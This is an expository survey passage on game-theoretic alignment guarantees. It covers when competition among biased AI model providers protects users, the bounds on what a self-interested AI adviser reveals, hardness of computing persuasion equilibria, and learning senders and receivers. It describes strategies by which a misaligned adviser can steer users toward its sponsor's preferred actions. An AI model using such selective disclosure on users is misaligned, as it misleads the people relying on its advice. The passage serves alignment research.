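Let x be the share of patients who get the right drug, and z the share who get A. Firm A's payoff is then x + 4z − 2 and firm B's is x − 4z + 2. Either firm could switch to a model that tells the doctor everything, and she would then prescribe correctly whatever the other model said. That would give firm A 0.6 and firm B 1.4. In equilibrium, neither firm gains by switching, so

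x + 4z − 2 ≥ 0.6

x − 4z + 2 ≥ 1.4

Adding these inequalities gives 2x ≥ 2, so x is 1 and every patient gets the right drug. If any patients got the wrong drug, at least one firm would be better off revealing the truth, which it could do on its own.

Collina and colleagues' general proof has the same steps. In any equilibrium, no provider gains by switching to the rule that a perfectly aligned provider would choose. This gives one inequality per provider, and the proof adds them up using the weights. The combined payoff is within ε of the user's both before and after the switch, so she gets at least what a perfectly aligned model would give her, minus 2ε.

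The inequalities can be added only if the user would do the same thing whichever provider switched. This is guaranteed if an aligned model could lead her to the action that is best given everything she and the models know. If the model can only give her good estimates, a tiny difference between two estimates might change her choice, so what she does might depend on which provider switched.

### A user who chooses by quantal response

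One way round this problem is for the user's choices to change gradually with her beliefs. Under *quantal response*, she chooses better actions more often, but not always. If μₐ is the payoff she expects from action a, she chooses it with probability

exp(λμₐ) / (sum of exp(λμ_b) over all actions b)

The number λ measures how sensitive the user is to differences in payoff. If two actions have expected payoffs of 0.6 and 0.5, she chooses the better one 73 percent of the time when λ is 10 and 99 percent of the time when λ is 50. With n actions, her average payoff is at most ln(n)/λ below the expected payoff of the best action.

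In this version, the user also honestly tells the models, in every round, what payoff she expects from each action. Her information and the models' must be *substitutes*, meaning that hers helps her less once she knows theirs. This is typically true of two noisy readings of the same thermometer, but not of two halves of a password. Then her loss in every equilibrium is at most 2ε + ln(n)/λ, plus an error that shrinks as the conversation gets longer.

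That error shrinks very slowly. Even with two actions and ε = 0, the formula guarantees a loss of no more than 0.1 only after about 10²⁸ rounds of conversation. Real conversations may do much better than this worst-case bound, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

### A user who picks one adviser

Collina and colleagues' third version is closer to how a hospital might buy software. The user tests every model, then uses only the one that gives her the highest expected payoff. Providers she rejects still care what she does. Firm A, for example, wants her to prescribe its drug even if she rejects its model.

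Here the guarantee needs no assumption about how much she could learn from an aligned model. If she were losing more than 2ε compared with the best rule an aligned provider could offer, any provider could win her over by offering that rule. She would then use only that provider's model, so her actions would be the same whichever provider made the offer. Adding the inequalities as before therefore rules out a loss of more than 2ε.

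### Testing the condition and the competition

Collina and colleagues tested whether real preferences meet the condition by comparing a "user" with a pool of language models that had rated the same items or answered the same questions. They found the non-negative weights on the models' responses that best reproduced the user's, then measured the squared error on items they had held back.

| Data | User | Advisers | Error of the best combination |
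|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS: 1,000 moral scenarios | GPT-4.1-mini, told to judge like an ordinary person | The same model with 100 rewordings of that prompt | 52% below the best single adviser |
| MovieLens: film ratings | Average human rating | 100 prompts describing an average viewer | 75% below the best single adviser |
| OpinionQA: US opinion surveys | Individual respondents, 50 per survey | Nine language models | Below the best single model in the four surveys shown |

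On MovieLens, a simple average of the advisers did worse than the best single adviser, so the choice of weights matters. The pattern was similar when the advisers had very different instructions, such as to judge as a utilitarian or to rate films as an action fan.

These tests concern only the premise that a good combination exists, since none of the models were competing. The theorem also depends on the largest error over all actions and states, and a lower average error doesn't show that the largest one is small. The ETHICS test is especially easy, because the user and the advisers are the same model with slightly different prompts.

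Collina and colleagues also show that the condition is likely to hold if many providers try to match the user's preferences and make independent errors. But with 10 actions and 100 states, their formula requires about 2,100 providers to guarantee an ε of 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. Far fewer might be enough with well-chosen weights, but models trained on similar data probably make similar errors, which don't average out.

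A separate set of simulations, with at most six providers per game, tested what happens when providers compete to be the one the user picks. Each provider began with the rule it would choose if it had no rivals. Rejected providers then took turns offering a new rule whenever it would benefit both them and the user, until none of them could make such an offer.

In one of the artificial games, for example, the best action in each of three states gives the user 0.92 and a safe action gives her 0.78. Each of three providers profits from the best action in a different state, and in the other two states it prefers the safe action to the best one. If the states are equally likely, the user averages 0.83 with only the first provider. The second can win her by recommending the best action in its own state as well as in the first's, which raises her average to 0.87. The third can then win her by recommending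 the best action in all three states, which raises her average to 0.92.

In the simulations, the user always got at least the payoff the theorem guarantees, and usually more. Adding just a second provider helped her substantially in most cases. Since the theorem already proves the lower bound, the useful finding is how often she exceeded it. In the formulas, however, she follows every recommendation, even one that reveals the state. In the example with two providers, the safe recommendation comes only in the third state, so a Bayesian user would recognise that state and take the best action instead.

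### When competition doesn't protect the user

The condition isn't enough if providers ignore one another. Collina and colleagues show this with a court case in which two thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. When the judge convicts, the prosecutor gets the same payoff as she does and the defence lawyer gets 0. When she acquits, the lawyers' payoffs are swapped, so they always add up to hers.

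Suppose each side designs its report as if the judge would hear nothing else. Without evidence she would convict everyone, so the prosecutor reveals nothing. The lawyer reports "innocent" for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones, which is just enough to make her acquit them. Her average payoff is 5/3, compared with 2 if she knew the truth. She would also get 5/3 by convicting everyone, so the advice doesn't help her. A prosecutor who took the lawyer's report into account wouldn't stay silent, since even revealing everything would double his payoff from 2/3 to 4/3. These two reports are therefore not an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the judge gets 2. So having several models with different biases is not enough to ensure that a user is well informed. Their providers also have to take into account what the user hears from the others.

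Biases that all providers share don't cancel. Suppose firm A sponsors both medical models. In one equilibrium, the first model recommends A to 80 percent of patients, as before, and the second gives no useful information. Neither can improve on this for firm A, so the doctor is right only 60 percent of the time, and adding more models with the same sponsor needn't help. Smaller shared biases do less damage. If every provider gains an extra 0.1 when the user takes certain actions, and their other biases cancel, she loses at most 0.1. Providers could share a bias like this if they all want her to keep using their products.

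Collusion is a threat mainly when providers can pay each other. If ε is 0, the providers' combined payoff rises and falls with the user's, so no outcome can be better than the truth for every provider with a positive weight. An agreement to mislead her would therefore leave at least one of them worse off unless the others compensated it. Suppose the two drug firms have biases of 4 and 1 and merge. Their total payoff is twice the doctor's, plus 3 when she prescribes A or minus 3 when she prescribes B. Each unnecessary prescription of A lowers the merged firm's payoff by 2 because it hurts the doctor, but raises it by 6 because of the firm's bias, so the firm goes back to recommending A for 80 percent of patients.

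The assumption that the user can judge the models may be the weakest. If one model is right 95 percent of the time and another 90 percent, she needs to check about 150 separate cases for each to have a 95 percent chance of picking the better one. If she notices only improvements larger than some amount η, the guarantee in the selection game weakens, and she may lose as much as 2ε or η, whichever is larger. That is tolerable when η is small, but sometimes she can't check the answers. A doctor, for example, may never learn whether the other drug would have worked better, so she may choose the model that sounds most convincing.

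Competition could make the advice worse. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. El (2025) warns in *Moloch's Bargain* that market competition for audiences can erode language models' alignment and create a race to the bottom. Both are consistent with Collina and colleagues' theorems, which assume that users draw correct conclusions from what they hear.

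The theorems also rely on commitment, which an AI model's fixed weights provide for a while. But Collina and colleagues acknowledge that cheap talk may describe AI agents better as they become more able to change over time.

### Many users with different preferences

A model that serves one user well may serve another badly. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the selection game to many users, each of whom picks one provider. In the *personalised* game, a provider can commit to a different conversation rule for each user. In the *anonymous* game, it must use the same rule for everyone, as with a model that anyone can download.

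The basic condition has two parts. A provider's payoff must be a sum of separate terms, one for each user's action, and each user's own payoff must be close to a non-negative combination of the providers' terms for her. In the personalised game, this condition guarantees every user nearly the payoff that a perfectly aligned provider could give her. The aligned provider in this comparison has only the information that all the relevant providers share, so the guarantee doesn't cover knowledge that only one of them has.

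The same condition can fail completely in the anonymous game. A version of Collina and colleagues' example has two users and ten equally likely states. Each user gets 0.8 for an action that matches the state, 0.1 for doing nothing and 0 for a wrong action. A guess earns 0.08 on average, so without advice both users do nothing. Provider 1 gets 1/3 if user 1 matches the state and 2/3 if user 2 does nothing. Provider 2's preferences are the reverse.

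If the providers can't tell the users apart, revealing the state informs both users and gives each provider 1/3, while silence gives each provider 2/3. They stay silent, and each user gets 0.1. With personalisation, the providers face a prisoner's dilemma, because provider 1 gains 1/3 by informing user 1 whatever its rival does, and provider 2 gains 1/3 by informing user 2. Both users are informed, which raises each user's payoff from 0.1 to 0.8 and lowers each provider's from 2/3 to 1/3.

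Anonymous models can still serve every user under a stronger condition: each relevant provider's payoff must be close to a non-negative combination of the users' payoffs. If these providers can also reveal everything they know, each user loses at most 2ε/λ\*, where λ\* is the largest weight that any of them puts on her. (This λ\* is unrelated to the λ in quantal response.) A user has little protection if every provider puts a small weight on her. With ε = 0.01 and λ\* = 0.05, for example, she could lose up to 0.4.

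A new user can break this guarantee for the others. In Collina and colleagues' example, a single provider reveals the state to its only user, who gets a payoff of 1. A second user with the same preferences then arrives, and the provider strongly prefers this newcomer to do nothing. It therefore stops revealing the state, and the first user's payoff falls to 2/3. In the personalised game, the original users keep their guarantees whatever the newcomer wants.

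Collina and colleagues tested both conditions on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. Adding models to a combination improved its fit to the groups' answers, but some groups were consistently harder to fit, among political groups the very conservative. The fitting error was about 30 to 40 percent larger for the stronger condition than for the basic one. For the worst-served group, 1/λ\* ranged from about 7 with the best single model to more than 10,000 with the worst, and adding one or two models reduced it by orders of magnitude. Even a value of 7 would turn an ε of 0.05 into a possible loss of 0.7.

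Personalisation also makes the models harder to judge. Every user can read a published test of an anonymous model and learn something about the rule she will face. If the provider uses a different rule for each user, a user can't rely on other people's results and may have to check the 150 cases herself.

### One misaligned adviser

Even without competition, a Bayesian user can ignore the advice, so she never does worse than she would by relying on her prior. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) ask how much better she might do. In their model, an AI system knows the answers to n yes-or-no questions and commits to a rule for what it will reveal. The user wants to get as many answers right as possible, while the system's only aim is to make her answer "yes" as often as possible.

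Let R₀ be the number of answers she expects to get right from her prior alone. Yachbes and Tardos prove that, when the system uses a rule that is best for itself, she gets at most

(n + R₀)/2

right on average. If there are 100 questions and she would get 60 right without help, the system's advice can raise her score to at most 80, while an aligned system with the same knowledge would give her 100. Since she can always get at least half right on her own, the advice can never improve her score by more than 50 percent. This is a ceiling on her score, and the only guaranteed minimum is the 60 she started with.

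The ceiling comes from a strategy the system can always use. The system draws a second set of answers at random from the prior and shows her both sets without saying which is true. If either set has a yes for some question, she is at least 50 percent sure that the answer is yes, so she can answer yes. The system's best rule must produce at least as many yeses as this strategy. Beyond a certain number, extra yeses can only come from questions whose true answer is no, which limits how many she can get right.

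If the answers are independent, the user gains nothing from the advice, because the system can treat each question separately and leave her indifferent between yes and no wherever her prior favours no. If the answers are nearly independent, so that every combination has at least 95 percent of the probability it would have under independence, the advice adds at most 5 correct answers out of 100.

The user can gain when the answers are related, because one message then affects her beliefs about several questions. To get a yes on some questions, the system may have to reveal the answers to others. Yachbes and Tardos construct a case with six questions in which her expected score rises from 3.1 to 3.9, an improvement of about 26 percent. The largest possible improvement is therefore between 26 and 50 percent, but they do not determine its exact value.

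## How agents compute or learn these equilibria

The prosecutor's best test takes a few lines of algebra to find. In a larger game, an equilibrium is a doubtful prediction if the players cannot reach it by calculation or by trial and error.

A problem is *tractable* if some algorithm solves every instance in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the instance's size. Nobody knows such an algorithm for any *NP-hard* problem, and most researchers believe none exists. Both terms describe the worst cases in a family of games, so a particular game in a hard family may still be easy to solve.

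### Which equilibria are hard to compute

A committed sender with one receiver can compute his best strategy with a linear program if he can list the states. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites Dughmi and Xu for this method. With 100 states and five actions, the sender chooses 500 probabilities subject to 20 obedience inequalities, and a computer can solve the program almost instantly. But if a state consists of 30 yes-or-no facts, there are over a billion states, too many to write the program down in practice.

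Finding some cheap-talk equilibrium is trivial, because babbling is always one, but finding the best one for the sender is NP-hard. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues prove this in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023). They also show that, when payoffs run from 0 to 1, it is NP-hard to find an equilibrium that gives the sender within 1/113,792 of his best equilibrium payoff, though cruder approximations may be easier. Even deciding whether the sender can do better than babbling is NP-hard.

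One of their examples shows what the calculation must achieve. The two states are equally likely, and each cell lists the sender's payoff first and the receiver's second.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 0 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | −2, −2 | 3, −5 |
| State 1 | 3, −5 | −2, −2 | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |

A committed sender moves the receiver's belief that the state is 1 to either 1/4 or 3/4. She takes action 2 at 1/4 and action 3 at 3/4, which gives him 1 on average. Without commitment, he would send the message that leads to action 2 when the state is 0 and the one that leads to action 3 when it is 1, so the messages would reveal the state. The receiver can make him willing to send the vague messages again by randomising. In his best equilibrium without commitment, she chooses equally between actions 1 and 2 at a belief of 1/4, and between actions 3 and 4 at 3/4,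 so each message gives him 0.5 in each state and he is willing to send both.

The beliefs therefore have to make the receiver willing to randomise, and her randomising has to make the sender willing to create those beliefs. Babichenko and colleagues trace the difficulty to two restrictions on a sender without commitment. In each state he can use only the messages that are best for him in that state, and he can't deviate to a belief that none of his usual messages produces. Linear programming could handle either restriction alone. With both, their proof can turn a logic puzzle into a cheap-talk game. The puzzle is to give true-or-false values to as many variables as possible without making any clause false, and the sender's best payoff is proportional to the largest number of variables that can be given values. Finding his best equilibrium is therefore at least as hard as solving the puzzle,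 which is NP-hard.

Rival senders create a different difficulty. When the prosecutor had to allow for the defence lawyer's witness, he was in effect presenting the same test publicly to two judges, one whose belief in guilt the witness had raised to 0.39 and one whose belief the witness had lowered to 0.22. A test that persuades only the first judge gives a conviction rate of 36 percent, and the prosecutor got a higher rate with the more accurate test that persuades both.

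That comparison is easy, but a rival with many possible messages creates many such judges, and the sender has to decide which of them to persuade and of what. Dughmi and Xu showed that choosing a public message for many receivers is NP-hard. Hossain and colleagues use that result to prove that finding one sender's best response is NP-hard when there are many states and actions, even if he has only one rival. It remains NP-hard even if he accepts an error of 1/n⁶, where n is the number of states.

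They also prove that finding any equilibrium among several senders is *PPAD-hard* in general, or at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game, for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. The exception is an equilibrium that fully reveals the receiver's best action, which is easy to find when she has a unique best action in each state and the senders have enough messages. For example, with nine actions and three senders who have three messages each, two senders can each send one base-3 digit of the best action's number, and the third can send the remainder when the sum of those digits is divided by 3. Any two messages then identify the action, so no sender can change the receiver's choice alone.

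| Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| One committed sender, one receiver, a list of states | Tractable |
| One committed sender, public messages to many receivers | NP-hard |
| Cheap talk, any equilibrium | Trivial |
| Cheap talk, the sender's best equilibrium | NP-hard, but tractable with two actions, a fixed number of states, or a sender who wants the same thing in every state |
| Several committed senders, one sender's best response | NP-hard with two senders |
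| Several committed senders, any equilibrium | PPAD-hard, apart from cases such as full revelation |

Private messages don't always avoid these problems. *Bayesian Persuasion with Sequential Games* (2019) studies receivers who move in turn and decide whether to obey before they hear their recommendations. The sender's problem is tractable with two receivers and NP-hard with three or more.

Some predictions hold even if agents do not find their best responses. Collina and colleagues' guarantee for users of rival AI models requires only that no provider would gain by switching to the rule an aligned provider would use. A provider can check that one alternative without searching through all the others.

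### Receivers who learn from past cases

A judge who can't work out what a report means may still learn from experience how much to trust it. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) studies a receiver who learns this way and a sender who doesn't commit. In each round, the receiver's algorithm uses past results to choose a response to every possible message. The sender then chooses his rule for that round, and afterwards the receiver gets some feedback on how well her action did.

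Her *regret* is how much more she would have earned with the best fixed plan, which gives one action for each message. Her *swap regret* compares her earnings with a wider set of alternatives, in which she replaces one of her actions with another wherever she used it after a given message, such as acquitting every time she gave a light sentence after g. A learning algorithm is *no-regret*, or *no-swap-regret*, if her average regret, or swap regret, per round shrinks to zero.

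A version of the court case with two possible sentences for the defendant shows why the difference matters. A light sentence gives the judge a payoff of 3 if the defendant is guilty and −2 if he is innocent, a heavy one gives her 4 and −6, and an acquittal gives her 0. She should acquit if she believes the probability of guilt is below 0.4, give a light sentence if it is from 0.4 to 0.8, and give a heavy one if it is higher. The prosecutor gets 1 from a light sentence and 2 from a heavy one. With commitment and a prior probability of guilt of 0.3, he can get at most 0.75 per case on average.

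Now suppose that after each g the judge chooses whatever would have earned her the most over all past g reports, and breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour. He can first build up trust in g and then use it up. (The table ignores chance variation.)

| Cases | g reports: guilty, innocent | Judge's response to g | Prosecutor's total | Judge's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 400 | 120, 30 | Heavy sentence | 300 | 300 |
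| Next 600 | 180, 420 | Light sentence | 600 | −300 |
| All 1,000 | 300, 450 | | 900 | 0 |

In the last 600 cases, the prosecutor reports g for everyone, so the report is uninformative. But the share of all past g reports that were right falls only gradually, from 80 to 40 percent, and the judge keeps sentencing. The prosecutor's average payoff is 0.9 per case. The judge's regret is zero, because always acquitting or always giving a light sentence after g would also have given her a payoff of 0. Her swap regret is 300, the amount she would have gained by acquitting whenever she gave a light sentence.

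Lin and Chen bound the gap between such a sender's average payoff and the commitment payoff, U\*. If the receiver's average regret is δ, he can get at least U\* minus a multiple of √δ by using the same rule in every round. If her average swap regret is δ, he can't get more than U\* plus a multiple of δ, even if he knows her algorithm and changes his rule over time. Against some learners with low regret but high swap regret, he can get much more than U\*, as in the example.

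The original court case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the judge's average regret is 0.0001. The prosecutor uses a slightly more accurate test than his ideal one, so that after g the judge gains 0.01 more on average from convicting than from acquitting. This test reports g in 59.4 percent of cases. Each acquittal after g lowers her expected payoff by 0.01, so she can acquit after g in at most 1 percent of all cases, and the conviction rate is at least 58.4 percent. A smaller margin would allow more of these acquittals, and a much larger one would make g reports too rare. The margin that best balances these two effects is roughly the square root of her regret.

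The judge's mistakes can't help the prosecutor nearly as much here. If convicting leaves her at most 0.0001 per case worse off than acquitting the same defendants would, she can convict at most 0.0001 more innocent defendants per case than guilty ones. Since only 30 percent of defendants are guilty, the conviction rate is at most 60.01 percent. The two-phase trick doesn't work because, with only two verdicts, a judge with little regret after each message also has little swap regret.

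So a prosecutor facing a learning judge can earn nearly his commitment payoff without ever committing. If the judges instead work out his incentives afresh in each case, a patient prosecutor can't average more than 30 percent. Such judges consider whether the prosecutor would gain by saying g now, while the learning judge looks at how often g was right in past cases. She needs feedback to do that, which a real judge may not get. Lin and Chen also note that the upper limit can fail when the receiver has private information.

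### When both sides of a conversation learn

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) let two simple reinforcement learners play Crawford and Sobel's game, in which a biased sender can credibly say only which interval the state lies in. The state was one of six evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. The sender had six messages with no built-in meaning, and the receiver had 11 actions. The sender's algorithm kept an estimate of each message's payoff in each state, and the receiver's kept an estimate of each action's payoff after each message. Both usually chose the option with the highest estimate but sometimes tried others, less often as time went on.

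The researchers ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias. Every run in the baseline design converged, usually to a Nash equilibrium, and the messages carried less information as the bias grew. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the learners reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one. They tended to reach the less informative of the two when the sender was nearly indifferent between them.

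The learners did less well at low biases. With states 0.2 apart, full revelation is an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1, but they reached it only when the bias was almost zero. More experimentation brought them closer to the best equilibrium. In one variation, where low states were more likely than high ones, the receiver ended up with a lower payoff than if she had ignored the messages. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation for this.

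They suggest that such learners fit human behaviour better than equilibrium does, because people in experiments reveal slightly less than the most informative equilibrium allows. But Cai and Wang, whom they cite, found this only at the smallest of the four biases they tested. At the other three, people revealed more than that equilibrium allows, so the evidence that these learners behave like people is weaker than they suggest.

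*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) finds no settled language when the sender is biased. The sender in this model also learns, but the receiver knows the sender's current rule and responds to it optimally. The sender never stops experimenting.

When the sender has no bias, babbling does not last. If the sender uses one message a little more often in a particular state, the receiver's response to that message moves towards that state. This raises the sender's payoff in that state, so the sender uses the message even more often. Calvano and colleagues prove that any rule the sender settles on gives both players most of the possible benefit from communication, and at least 98 percent of it in their main setting with 21 states.

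Experimentation can also prevent full revelation. Suppose the sender names the true state 90 percent of the time and picks a message at random otherwise. A message naming state 0.05 leads the receiver to choose 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095, while a message naming state 0 leads her to choose 0.05. In state 0.05, the sender does better by naming 0. The sender therefore learns to exaggerate, so states near the ends of the range come to share messages. Even the simulations that started from full revelation ended slightly below it.

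When the bias is larger than half the gap between states, no equilibrium is stable under this kind of learning. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the highest states shared a message, while most lower states had their own messages, whose meanings kept changing. In each of these lower states, the sender gradually switched to the message used in a higher one. The lowest message fell out of use, so the receiver came to treat it as uninformative, and the sender then started using it in middling states. Because the receiver kept up with these changes, both players did better on average than in the best Crawford-Sobel equilibrium. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the sender could always gain by changing its rule.

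The two studies differ in the receiver, the number of states and whether experimentation dies out, so they don't show which difference makes the language settle. Calvano and colleagues expect a receiver who learns more slowly than the sender to get less information. In their study, designers also face a dilemma over how quickly to reduce experimentation, because reducing it very slowly nearly always led an unbiased sender to full revelation but made a biased sender worse off.

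### Rewarding influence

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), free messages helped agents divide items when training rewarded them for each other's payoffs as well as their own. Agents with conflicting interests were harder to train because a receiver could learn to ignore the sender.

In 2019, Natasha Jaques and colleagues added a reward for influence, based on how much an agent's message changed what another agent did. Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this doesn't oblige the other agent to listen, and they quote Jaques and colleagues' observation that listeners paid attention only when it benefited them. The reward also measures the size of a change regardless of who gains from it, so a prosecutor with only this reward would value persuading the judge to acquit as much as persuading her to convict.

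Rewarding influence was also not enough when agents first had to find a way to communicate. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) put a sender in a maze where its messages worked only from a particular phone booth. A sender rewarded for influence failed to discover the booth, but one rewarded for being where its messages could carry information found it quickly.

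### Training a sender to be worth obeying

Lin and colleagues replaced the influence reward with the sender's own payoff and a version of obedience. In their *Markov signalling game*, the sender sees the full state at each step, but the receiver sees only part of it. The sender sends a message, the receiver acts, and the action determines the players' payoffs and the next state.

Messages make the receiver's learning problem change during training. The receiver observes the messages, so when the sender changes its rule for choosing them, the same message comes to mean something different. Messages also affect the receiver's actions, and therefore which situations it encounters and learns from. Early in training the messages are mostly random, so the receiver may learn to ignore them, and the sender then has no reason to make them informative.

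Reinforcement learning usually improves an agent by following a gradient, the direction in which a small change to its rule raises its payoff fastest. The *signalling gradient* is proportional to the average of

W(s, a) × [∇ log π(a | o, σ) + ∇ log φ(σ | s, o)]

Here W is the sender's expected total payoff when the receiver takes action a in state s, and o is what the receiver sees. The sender's rule φ gives the probability of message σ, and the receiver's rule π gives the probability of its action. Each ∇ measures the effect of changing the sender's settings. The last term is the usual one and makes successful messages more frequent. The term with π accounts for how changing the message would change the receiver's action. The researchers calculated it using a smoothed form of the message, which let the training signal pass through the receiver's network.

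The researchers call the usual gradient biased because it omits this term, but it isn't biased in every game. In a one-shot game with a fixed receiver and a finite list of messages, the usual gradient is exact because changing how often the sender uses a message doesn't change the receiver's response to it. The signalling gradient doesn't account for how the receiver will later relearn, which the researchers left for future work.

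Training penalizes the sender whenever its messages violate obedience, which requires that the receiver do at least as well by responding to the message it received as by responding as if it had received any other message. The messages describe the state instead of recommending an action, because a learning receiver may reject recommendations altogether if they are sometimes wrong.

The first experiment was the court case in another setting. A professor writes letters for students, one third of whom are strong, and gets 1 for each student hired. The employer gets 1 for hiring a strong student, −1 for a weak one and 0 for not hiring. The table shows which outcome each training method reached and the average payoffs for that outcome.

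| Training method | Outcome | Professor | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual gradient or signalling gradient | Babbling | 0 | 0 |
| DIAL, an earlier method for cooperative agents | Full revelation | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Either gradient with the obedience penalty | The professor's best committed rule | 2/3 | 0 |

The result here depended on the penalty, not on the choice of gradient. In the second experiment, the receiver moved around a small grid looking for a green apple it couldn't see. The sender knew where the green apple was but wanted the receiver to reach a red one. Lin and colleagues report that the signalling gradient was essential in this game.

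The penalty in their method has much the same effect as a commitment would, although they present the method as removing the need for commitment. The penalty stops the professor from writing a good letter for every student, and calculating it requires access to the employer's rule and payoffs during training. The message 1 also meant a strong student in some training runs and a weak one in others, so a new employer would have to learn the professor's code before it could use the letters. Cheng and You's persuaders, which also learned by reinforcement, avoided that problem by using ordinary language.
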